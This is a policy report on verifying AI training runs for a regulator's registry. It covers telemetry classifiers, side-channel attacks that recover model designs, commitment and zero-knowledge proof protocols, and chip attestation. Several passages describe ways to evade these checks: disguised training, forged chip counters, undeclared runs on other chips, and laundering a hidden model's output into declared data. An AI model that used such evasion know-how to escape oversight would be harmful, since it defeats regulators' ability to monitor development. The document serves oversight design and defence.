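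The rival would learn a plausible range for the model's size and roughly what it cost. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 43 million chip-hours in the example would cost about $86 million. The rival would not learn how many layers the model has, what training text and settings the developer chose, or whether it performs well.

### How much rivals know already

Outsiders already estimate some of these figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates the computing power that each major developer uses, including rented capacity. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing. Rivals can also study a model by using it. Ellis (2026) found in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that developers'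 limits on paid access do not fully hide their models' architectures.

Outsiders have been less successful at estimating individual training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the old US executive order, and many took considerably fewer. These totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that quotes Kaplan's article.

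Anthropic's rivals would therefore learn something from the true totals. A company that thought a leading model took 10^27 operations might believe it needed ten times as many chips as it really does. It would change its plans if it knew the correct figure, even though the figure doesn't show how Anthropic got such good results from so little computing.

Anthropic seems to agree that the numbers are valuable. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing them had a competitive downside, but that the issue had become too important for continued secrecy, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* from IT之家. The disclosure also makes Anthropic look efficient, so the company may benefit from it.

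Kaplan gave only an upper limit, and only for most models. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded that limit. *model size scaling in 2023 2031* suggests 1.3 × 10^27 operations for a model that was "probably Mythos 5", one of Anthropic's largest. A registry filing with the exact total would confirm or refute this estimate, which Kaplan's statement does not.

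Even vague cost figures can be used to estimate how much computation went into training a model. In March, Willison (2025) posted a note in which a commentator reported Anthropic's correction that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10^26-operation model. If the cost was $30 million and the price was $2 per chip-hour, Anthropic bought 15 million chip-hours. At the speed in the earlier example, that comes to about 2 × 10^25 operations. Both inputs are guesses, but the answer is probably right to within a factor of a few.

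But the totals are a poor guide to a model's quality. Kaplan compared several models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well they predict text before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on a general index of capability rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing this loss, and a rival could not tell from a chip count how Anthropic had achieved this.

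McCandlish also said Anthropic has recommended since June that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 operations, because the higher threshold misses some capable models. The 20,000 chips in the example would reach 10^25 operations in about two weeks. A registry with that threshold would be more useful to regulators, but it would also record many more runs, including some for models the developer had not yet announced.

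### Telling training from other work

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari tested how much detail a regulator needs to recognize training. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips report without slowing down: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer.

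Rahman and Tajdari's data came from about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200 data center chip. Some runs trained models of up to 70 billion parameters, and others used finished models, simulated physics, rendered video or mined cryptocurrency. They then built a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts the readings through a series of yes-or-no tests. It separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and did almost as well with five seconds of data as with thirty.

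The classifier works partly because training takes about three times as much computing per token as inference, and therefore more energy. Training across several chips also produces distinctive traffic between them. These differences do not depend much on the type of chip. When Rahman and Tajdari built the classifier without data from one type of chip and then tested it on that type, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on undisguised work.

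The classifier misclassified about 3 percent of the samples from other work as training. These false alarms matter for confidentiality because they give officials a reason to look more closely at innocent customers. If a provider checked 1,000 inference jobs once each, it might flag about 30. Repeated checks should clear many of them, but a job that resembles training may be flagged every time.

Someone who controls the host computer can also reset, suppress or forge a chip's counters, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). Unless the chip signs its readings, a regulator would have to trust the provider or measure something else.

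Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the electric current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open-weight models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

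Gargiulo and Kulp found that the most recognizable moment in training is when the chip updates the model's weights, which doesn't happen during inference. During the update, the chip spends more time moving data than calculating, so its power draw dips briefly.

A regulator would probably not need all 10 million readings. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in 256, accuracy fell from about 97 to 95 percent, because most of the useful signal varied slowly enough to show up in the smaller sample. Accuracy was lower, at 92 percent, when they kept twice as many readings, so small differences between these figures may be chance.

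In both studies, an operator who deliberately disguised its training could lower the detection rate.

The current measurements have other limits. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Their inference workloads processed blocks of text but did not generate answers one token at a time, as a chatbot does. This may have made inference harder to distinguish from training, because processing a block of text closely resembles the first part of a training step. But the tests don't show how well the classifier would work on a real chatbot service. A regulator would also need access to the building to install the probes, and probably someone on site to make sure they stayed in place.

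### Recovering a model's design from similar signals

Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because the readings contain no weights, training data or settings. But they did not report testing what someone could infer from the readings, and other researchers have learned a lot from the same kind of data.

Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, divide such attacks into those that need physical access to the hardware and those that work remotely through software. A registry would make possible something closer to a remote attack, because people could read its files without physical access to the chips.

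*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a remote attack on a data center chip shared by several cloud customers. The attacker, a customer with no special privileges, could read the chip's power draw and temperature about seven times a second. After two minutes of readings, the researchers' program identified the family of another customer's model with more than 89 percent accuracy on average. It identified the model's number of layers and attention heads (parts of a layer that relate words to one another) every time.

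These are two of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. Chaudhuri and colleagues took them more often, but two minutes of their data contains about 1,700 numbers, compared with about 1,100 for Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings taken once a second over the same time. These amounts are similar enough that the slower readings can't be assumed to be safe.

The attack was in some ways easier than stealing the design of a frontier model. The language models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the program had already been given other recordings of the same models. It also only had to choose from a list of known designs, which would probably not include a developer's most valuable one.

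Nvidia responded that customers with sensitive work should have telemetry turned off when they share a chip or use confidential computing, and that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. Turning telemetry off protects customers, but a regulator could not then use it to recognize training. A customer training a large model usually rents whole machines, so it would worry less about other customers on the same chip than about the people who could read the registry's files.

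In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover a model's design even when it is not on a list of known designs. They used an antenna to pick up radio emissions from five kinds of consumer graphics chip, and tested their program on 260 small networks it had not seen. The program identified the type of layer running at each moment with 97.6 percent accuracy, and settings such as layer size with 94 percent. The attack worked from up to six meters away, though with lower accuracy.

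Xiao and colleagues used the recovered designs to train copies of four image-recognition networks on the original data, and the copies came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. This shows that the recovered designs were accurate, but a thief would not normally have the original data and so might not be able to match the product.

Xiao and colleagues' program could recognize only the kinds of layer in its training data, and unusual designs were difficult for it. Accuracy also fell when the victim's chip was from a different generation than those used to build the program. The tests included BERT, an early language model, but for modern chatbot models the researchers showed only that the chips gave off similar-looking signals.

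Weights have been much harder to recover than architectures. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer image network on a small Nvidia chip by placing a probe at the chip and taking 20 billion readings a second. They also found traces of a language model's weights in emissions from a consumer graphics chip one meter away, behind glass, but described this part as exploratory. A registry is unlikely to collect any telemetry at close to 20 billion readings a second.

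| Experiment | Information sought | Readings per second | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Whether a chip is training | One of each of nine kinds | Nine kinds of chip | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference or non-AI work | 10 million, or about 38,000 after thinning | One H200; models of 4 to 21 billion parameters | 97% accuracy, or 95% after thinning |
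| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Model family, layers and attention heads | About seven each of power and temperature | A shared data center chip; language models of up to about 3 billion parameters | Over 89% for family, 100% for layers and heads |
| Xiao and colleagues | Layer types and settings | 8 million, reduced to 10,000 | Five consumer chips; 260 unseen small networks | 97.6% for layer types, 94% for settings |
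| Horvath and colleagues | Weights | 20 billion | A two-layer network on a small chip | Weights recovered |

### Would coarser data protect the design?

Coarsening, which means reducing the detail in a record before anyone else sees it, works well for totals. A provider could report that a customer used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations instead of giving the exact total of 6 × 10^25. If the model was trained on 20 to 100 tokens per parameter, the exact total implies 320 to 720 billion parameters, while the band implies 130 to 910 billion. The regulator can still tell whether the customer crossed a legal threshold if that threshold is at the edge of a band.

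It is harder to say how much coarsening would help with telemetry. Recognizing training may require much less information than recovering a design, because a classifier only has to choose between two or three answers, while a thief has to work out the type and size of every layer. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier also worked on models that were not in its training data, so it must rely largely on features that different designs share. Those features might survive a level of coarsening that removed the design-specific ones.

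The existing experiments don't show that thinned data is safe to share. Gargiulo and Kulp thinned their data to test the classifier, and their most heavily thinned data still had about 38,000 readings a second, nearly four times the 10,000 from which Xiao and colleagues recovered designs. One group measured current and the other radio emissions, so the comparison is rough.

Once-a-second telemetry is far coarser, but whether it is coarse enough to hide training details depends on the workload. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 imply that each training step, from one adjustment of the weights to the next, took about six seconds for much of the run. Readings taken every second could reveal a cycle that long. Anyone who also knew the number of chips could calculate the operations in each step. With a guess at the model's size, they could then estimate how much text the developer used per step, which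 is one setting in a training recipe.

Averaging the readings over a minute would hide a six-second cycle. It would also remove some of the information that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses, which includes how the readings rise and fall as well as their average level. Rahman and Tajdari did not report how accurate the classifier would be with one-minute averages.

Sending a summary instead of the raw readings has a similar problem. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier reduces each recording of 50 million readings to 30 numbers, but one of them is an estimate of how often the pattern repeats, which for a training run may reveal the length of a step.

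Even at a coarse nine readings a second per chip, 20,000 chips produce about 1.4 trillion readings in 90 days. Because a training run repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, someone with the whole record might recover details that no short sample would reveal. Collecting less data may therefore protect trade secrets better than collecting coarser data. Rahman and Tajdari needed only five seconds of data to classify undisguised work, so a provider could take short samples at unpredictable times and delete each one after classifying it.

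Monfared and colleagues proposed a method that does not use the chip's own counters. An outside party sends the chip small calculations and times the answers. A slow answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. This very coarse signal may show that a chip is in use but not whether it is training a model. The method may not be completely private, since Mohammadi and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Leaky DNN, that used delays on a chip shared by several users to recover details of a model's layers.

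None of the five experiments in the table tested both classifying workloads and recovering designs on the same data. All three groups that recovered designs or weights studied models doing inference, while a registry would mainly be interested in training. Nobody in these studies tried to recover a frontier model's design from the combined telemetry of thousands of chips. That could be harder than the published attacks because such models are larger and less familiar, or easier because the chips repeat the same work for months.

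Researchers could begin to fill this gap with Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, which are all published and cover 17 known models. They could remove detail from the recordings in stages and, at each stage, try to identify both the type of workload and the model. Random guessing would name the right model about 6 percent of the time. If accuracy fell close to that level for the model but stayed near 95 percent for the workload type, this would be the first direct support for coarsening the data. Recognizing one of 17 known models should be easier than reconstructing an unknown one, so this would be a fairly demanding test of privacy. However, it would cover only small models on a single chip.

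Until someone has done such a test, customers would be safer if the provider kept the readings and sent the registry only a label and a range for the total operations. But the registrar would then have to trust the provider to classify the work honestly, because it would not have the readings needed to check the label.

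## Cryptographic proofs about a training run

Cryptography could let a registrar check some claims about a training run without collecting more detail or taking the compute provider's word for them. The developer (the prover) commits to the details of the run in advance and later shows the registrar (the verifier) that they obey a rule. Neither the registrar nor the compute provider needs to see the details, so the developer keeps control of its secrets.

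### Commitments and guessing

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good modern function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to work back from a hash to the file. A developer can therefore hash its training data, its code and snapshots of its weights, give the registrar the hashes, and keep the files. If the developer later shows an inspector one of the files, the inspector can hash it and compare the result with the registered hash to see whether the file has changed.

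Anyone who has a hash can test guesses against it. Suppose a developer hashes a short file that lists a model's number of layers, width, batch size and learning rate. A rival who knows the file's format and can narrow each setting down to 100 plausible values has 100 million combinations to try. An ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes, and the one that matches reveals the settings. Similarly, a publisher that suspects a developer of training on its book can hash the book and look for a match among the hashes of the training documents. Model weights are safe from this because nobody could guess billions of numbers.

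A developer can prevent this guessing by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each file before hashing it. A guesser then has to guess the salt too, and a 256-bit salt has more possible values than any computer could try. Websites often store salts next to the passwords they protect, but a developer must keep these salts secret and reveal each one only with its file. Each file also needs its own salt, because revealing a shared salt with one file would expose the others to guessing.

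A training run may use millions of documents, so developers would combine the document hashes in a Merkle tree. They would hash them in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, called the root, remains. To prove that one document belongs to a set of a million, the developer reveals that document and about 20 hashes from the tree. One of these is the hash of a neighboring document, which again is safe to reveal only if it has a salt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for showing that an AI company ran the model it advertised, and includes a salt in every entry of the tree.

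### Shavit's protocol

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) used commitments to check the history of a training run. The Chinchilla of the title is a language model from 2022. The protocol has six steps:

1. Software built into each chip pauses it at random moments, copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's storage, and logs a hash of the copy. The developer cannot swap in false weights beforehand because it does not know when the pause will come.
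2. The developer saves a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the data in the order of use, and regular checkpoints, meaning full copies of the weights.
3. The developer sends the verifier hashes of the transcript and states which part of it produced each logged snapshot.
4. The verifier picks some chips at random, inspects them, and compares the hashes in their logs with the developer's report.
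5. The verifier picks segments of the transcript, each running from one checkpoint to the next. The developer loads the real files into an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the training from the first checkpoint, and compares the result with the second.
6. The cluster tests whether the run obeyed the rule, such as a limit on total operations or a ban on certain data, and reports only whether it passed.

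The comparison in step 5 has to allow a small difference, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. A developer could hide slight changes within that tolerance.

The verifier never sees the data, settings or weights. It receives hashes, the result, and possibly some basic figures, such as how far the weights moved between checkpoints. In Shavit's proposal, the developer supplies a hash for each training data point, so it would need to add salts to stop the verifier from testing whether particular documents were in the training data.

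Large runs are easier to catch than small ones because they leave snapshots on more chips. Shavit assumed a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each taking a snapshot every ten days on average. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations within a month, the verifier would need to inspect about 60 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, it would need to inspect about 24,000.

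Shavit left open the important problem of verifying that a transcript is genuine. A developer could claim that a suspicious snapshot was the random starting point of a new run. It could also divide one long run into several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Requiring every run to start from weights that a public formula generates from a short number would stop both tricks.

### How many segments to check

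If 1 percent of a run's segments are false, a randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 0.99. The chance that 300 random checks all land on honest segments is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9 percent. The verifier therefore finds at least one false segment with 95 percent probability:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The number of checks needed depends on how much of the run is false, and hardly at all on the run's length. Finding at least one false segment with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 checks if 0.1 percent of segments are false, and about 30,000 if 0.01 percent are. At the lower rate, 300 checks have only a 3 percent chance of including a false segment.

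The check works only if the developer commits to the whole transcript before learning which segments the verifier will pick, and if rerunning a false segment reliably exposes it. If rerunning exposes a false segment only half the time, the verifier's chance of success falls from 95 to 78 percent.

The segments also have to be short for sampling to save much work. A sample of 300 segments covers 3 percent of a run divided into 10,000 segments, but only 0.3 percent of a run divided into 100,000. Shorter segments require more checkpoints, however. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang calculate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model is about 810 gigabytes. Storing 10,000 such checkpoints would therefore take about 8 petabytes, and storing 100,000 would take about 81, before counting the additional values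 that many training methods keep for each weight.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the problem of false training transcripts. In it, a prover must show which data produced a given set of weights. Earlier research on "proof of learning" tried something similar, but other researchers found ways to forge its transcripts. For example, a forger could invent training examples that pushed the model toward weights chosen in advance.

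Choi and colleagues blocked this by making the order of the training data depend on its contents. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed. Public formulas turn the seed into the starting weights and a shuffled order for the documents. Changing one character of one document changes the seed and reshuffles all the documents, so a forger cannot choose examples to suit a particular moment in training.

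They also found a sign of training that the verifier can check with little computing. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. The verifier can measure this by subtracting the model's error on a training document from its average error on documents it has never seen. In a genuine transcript, the difference is usually largest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment that included the document. Testing 1 percent of the data and checking the seed together take about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training, not counting any segments the verifier repeats.

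| Check | What it can catch | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Data invented afterwards to fit the finished model | Hashes of the data, the starting weights and the claimed order |
| Memorization | Invented checkpoints, or declared data that the developer skipped | Checkpoints and a sample of the data |
| Repeated training | Extra data that the developer did not declare | Checkpoints, all the data for that segment, code and settings |

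The checks detected several simulated forgeries on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, including one that joined two training runs and one that filled the gap between two checkpoints with averages of them. Memorization tests could not detect undeclared data, because the verifier did not know which documents to test. Repeating the training for the affected segment did detect it, including in a case where the undeclared data came from a different source and made up only 5 percent of the segment.

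A developer could still escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to a few segments. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot commit to data that the model has not yet generated. This is a bigger gap in 2026 than in 2023, since leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

The other gap is confidentiality, because the seed check can work with hashes of the data but the other two checks need the real data and weights. Choi and colleagues assumed that the verifier would see this material and keep it secret. They suggested Shavit's isolated cluster as a way to avoid this disclosure.

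### Turning a computation into equations

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for anyone else to open the files. Consider a tiny model with two secret weights, 3 and 5. It multiplies them by two public inputs, 2 and 4, and adds the results to get 26. The prover writes this as three equations:

- first product = first weight × 2
- second product = second weight × 4
- first product + second product = 26

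The prover commits to the weights and the products, then proves that the committed numbers satisfy the equations. The inputs, the output and the commitments are public, while the weights and products stay hidden. For steps that are not simple arithmetic, such as exponentials, the prover can show that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

A real model needs billions of such equations, and checking a random sample could easily miss a single false one. Proof systems avoid this by encoding all the numbers as a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials built from a million numbers can agree at only about a million values of x. If the verifier picks x at random from a vastly larger set, a prover who changed even one number will almost certainly fail the check. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a related method to prove language model outputs, and Solberg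 calculates that a false claim would pass its interactive form with a probability of about one in 10^31.

The prover also has to mix random numbers into the proof so that the values it reveals don't leak the secrets. Sable leaves this out. Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public, because about 20,000 unmasked proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes another shortcut by having the prover open a random path through the model, including the weights along it. The verifier can check this in about 12 milliseconds, but it learns some of the weights each time.

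Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals the statement it proves. In the tiny model, the verifier learns that twice the first weight plus four times the second is 26. One more output, from suitably different inputs, would let the verifier solve for both weights. A registry should therefore ask for proofs of yes-or-no statements, such as "this run used fewer than 10^26 operations", rather than exact figures.

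### What the equations reveal about the architecture

The verifier has to know which equations to check, and their form can reveal the model's design. For example, a table of weights with 8,192 rows suggests how wide the model is. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the architecture as public. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that produces a separate proof of a few kilobytes for each layer, which lets many machines work in parallel. But the system also publishes a hash of each layer's output, so anyone can count the layers.

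A developer could disguise a model's size by padding the equations to a fixed maximum, but this adds proving work that the model does not need. The time a proof takes can also reveal the model's size, so Song's design requires that neither the size nor the arrival time of proofs depend on secrets. The design hides the weights and prompts but still fixes the rough dimensions of some models. Song leaves full concealment of the architecture to later work.

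Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a more general solution. Their verifier would approve one public checking program that works for any model of the type they cover. The program would read the architecture from a private file, and the verifier would see only the file's hash. The researchers concede that outsiders could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale, which they say developers already disclose to regulators. This would not reassure every developer, since OpenAI has declined to publish even the size of GPT-4.

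### What proofs cost in 2026

Proofs of inference have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI* reports tests in which zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one use of a 7-billion-parameter model. By November 2026, Sable could prove 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Solberg puts the cost of that proof at 6.4 cents. Ordinary processors are much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 to 526 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 models on 32 processor threads.

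Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, works on a much larger model and hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. Each proof normally checks one token of the model's output.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
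|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One use of a model | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 183 kilobytes | Yes |
| FlashProve | The next token after a 1,024-token text | 401 billion | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 | About 18.8 megabytes | Yes |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 mebibytes | No |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | 17 to 20 mebibytes | Yes, by design |
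| Kaizen | One step of training | 10.1 million | 882 seconds | 1.63 megabytes | Yes |

The proofs still take far longer than the computing they check. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and Song estimates that FlashProve takes about 71 to 93 times as long as an efficient server needs to process the same text.

Both systems also prove the computations of a slightly different model from the one a company would normally run. Their equations use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86 percent of the time. A company would have to serve this version to customers for the proof to cover the answers they receive. An honest company that served the original would sometimes be unable to produce a proof. Song points out that these failures could also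 leak information, because they depend on hidden values inside the model.

Song instead checks random samples of the original computation and allows for rounding. This avoids the substitute model but gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

Training is harder to prove. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a system from 2024, took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters. A million steps at that speed would take 28 years, and a 400-billion-parameter model is about 40,000 times as large as that network. VeriLoRA, a newer system, can prove one step on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. But it covers only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights.

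Liang and colleagues' method, zkLLMPoT, checks the finished model instead of the training process. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses test questions, so it can't tailor the model to them. The developer then proves how well the model did. The computation required does not grow with the length of the training run, although the published times are sums of separate benchmarks, not timings of one complete proof. The method could help enforce a rule about what models can do, but it would not show how much computing or which data went into them.

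In the earlier example, 20,000 chips run for 90 days at a cost of $86 million. If proving the training cost 50 times as much as the training, the proof would occupy the same chips for 12 years and cost about $4.3 billion. This estimate is optimistic because the factor of 50 comes from proofs of inference that don't hide the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving training would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training.

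Sampling could make proofs affordable. If the developer divided the run into 100,000 segments and proved only 300, the proofs would cover 0.3 percent of the computing. If proving a segment cost 50 times as much as running it, the proofs would add 15 percent to the cost of the run.

### A design for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues take sampling further in a design published in June 2026. Before training, the developer commits to the architecture, data and starting weights. During training, its chips hash several intermediate results from every layer at every step, while a separate device hashes the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks a step and some entries in that step's tables of numbers. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen entries follow from the committed values.

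For each large multiplication, the auditor would check 4,605 random entries. If 1 percent of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be one in 10^20. The proofs would apply to the rounded decimals that the chips actually use. A proof covering many samples would be about 200 kilobytes.

The design lets the developer publish a maximum number of operations. Each proof adds to a running total and shows that the total has not passed the maximum. This would suit a registry, because if the developer sets the maximum at the legal threshold, the registrar can check that the run stayed below it. But the running total is public, so the registrar also learns how many operations the run used. A proof could in principle hide the total behind a commitment and show only that it was below the maximum, but the published design does not do this.

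Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to produce exactly the same results every time. Producing the proofs would add a fraction of a percent more. Nobody has built the system. The researchers expect a working prototype to take about three years, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training across several data centers, so it would leave out much of how companies now build leading models.

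### Runs that the developer leaves out

A proof about a declared run cannot show that the developer had no other runs. Suppose a developer owns 30,000 chips, declares a 90-day run on 20,000 of them, and proves everything about it correctly. The remaining 10,000 could complete about 3 × 10^25 operations in the same period without affecting the proof. The developer could also rent chips from another provider.

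Shavit acknowledges that publishing hashed transcripts would not prove that a company had trained nothing else. The protocol's logs and inspections are meant to deal with this, but they work only if the verifier knows about every chip. To prove that there was no hidden run, the verifier therefore needs an account of all the developer's computing capacity from a source outside the proof.

A hidden run can also contribute to a declared one. A developer could secretly train a powerful model, use it to write training text for a second model, and declare only the second. Every document in the declared data would match its hash, and rerunning any segment of the training would give the right result. The proof would correctly show how many operations went into training the second model but omit the much larger number that went into producing its data.

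## Attestation by chips and confidential computing

In attestation, a chip with its own secret key signs a statement of which software is running on it. This takes much less computation than proving a whole training run with cryptography, which could take many times as much as the run itself. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) found in *PAL\*M* that producing the signed evidence took about a second for a job that lasted more than five hours. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics, attestation requires everyone to trust the company that made the chip.

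Chips usually offer attestation as part of confidential computing, where a protected part of the machine is meant to hide the workload from the compute provider. Attestation gives the registrar evidence about what ran there.

### One attestation from start to finish

An AI server combines ordinary processors with AI chips, and both have to attest. With Intel processors and Nvidia chips, the process goes roughly like this:

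1. During manufacture, the maker fixes a secret signing key in each chip. No software can read this key, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The maker also issues certificates that let anyone check whether a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hash with the earlier ones. The final value is a fingerprint of everything that loaded. Engineers call this step measurement.
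3. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number. Nobody could have predicted it, so the machine cannot answer with an old report.
4. The processor puts the fingerprint, the challenge and the program's result into a report. A separate protected program checks that nobody has altered the report, then signs it. The AI chip supplies its own signed report on its firmware and settings.
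5. The verifier checks the signatures against the makers' certificates, looks for its challenge, and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expected. It also checks whether the firmware has known flaws.

Nvidia runs an online service that does part of the last step by comparing reports with reference values for unmodified machines.

Developers can use the same check to protect their secrets. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a service that holds the decryption key for a model and releases it only to a machine that has passed attestation. The provider can then host the model without having the key.

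### Reporting a single fact about a run

Suppose a registrar only needs to know whether a training run stayed below 10^26 operations. It could approve a public counting program that runs in the protected part of the machine. The program would load the developer's secret training code, count the operations that the code sends to the AI chips, and report only whether the total was below the threshold. The registrar would receive this result with signed evidence that the approved program produced it.

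The training code must not be able to tamper with the counter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem by running the material under test in a sandbox, where it cannot alter the program that writes the report. If the training code ran in such a sandbox, the registrar would need to inspect the counting program but not the training code.

A frontier run would need many reports because Nvidia's current protection covers at most eight chips together. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would need at least 2,500 protected environments, each with its own count. Another approved program could add up the counts and report to the registrar only whether the total exceeds the threshold.

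Even so, the registrar would usually learn several other things:

- The software's fingerprint shows when someone changes the program. If the fingerprint also covered the developer's own code, it would show whether two sites were running the same thing.
- The certificates identify individual chips, so the registrar could follow a chip from one report to the next.
- The challenges date the reports, and a series of reports could show when a run began and ended.
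- The number of chips that attest gives a good idea of the run's scale.

The adding program could hide the chips' identities and number, but then the registrar could not check the reports against a list of known chips to see whether any were missing.

Some designs reveal more. Chantasantitam and colleagues' training reports contain hashes of the architecture, the settings, the data and the finished model. As defined in their paper, these hashes are unsalted, so a verifier could test guesses about a short settings file in the way the previous section described.

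### Whom everyone has to trust

A false attestation could lead the registrar to accept a run that broke the rules, or lead a developer to release its weights to an unprotected machine.

Protected areas on a chip, called trusted execution environments (TEEs), depend on the chip maker to design them correctly and guard its keys. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone who could certify keys in the maker's name could produce valid reports about software that never ran, even without a chip.

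Who writes the counting program matters too, because the hardware will sign the program's answer even if it is wrong. The fingerprint must also cover every setting that affects the answer. If the program read its threshold from a file left out of the measurement, a developer could change 10^26 to 10^27 without changing the fingerprint. Such gaps occur in practice. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI design in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed that incomplete measurement is a source of vulnerabilities.

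Finally, someone has to decide which fingerprints to approve. A fingerprint is only a string of characters, so the approver must connect it to source code that people have reviewed. The most reliable way is a reproducible build, in which anyone can turn the same source code into an identical program, and therefore get the same fingerprint. Most software is not yet built this way.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. This may not trouble an American registrar checking American developers, but a registrar in China or Malaysia would have to consider whether the US government could make one of these companies certify a false key. The legal limits on forced decryption discussed earlier might help a company resist, but a foreign government could not count on them. Sanctions might also stop a chipmaker from offering its checking service in some countries. Foreign customers are at risk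 too, because a false report could cause a key service to release their weights.

Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on chip makers from one country. One remedy is to require reports from hardware made by companies in different countries. This makes a false result less likely, but Schnabl and colleagues note that it also puts the secrets in more places, and a single compromised machine is enough to leak them.

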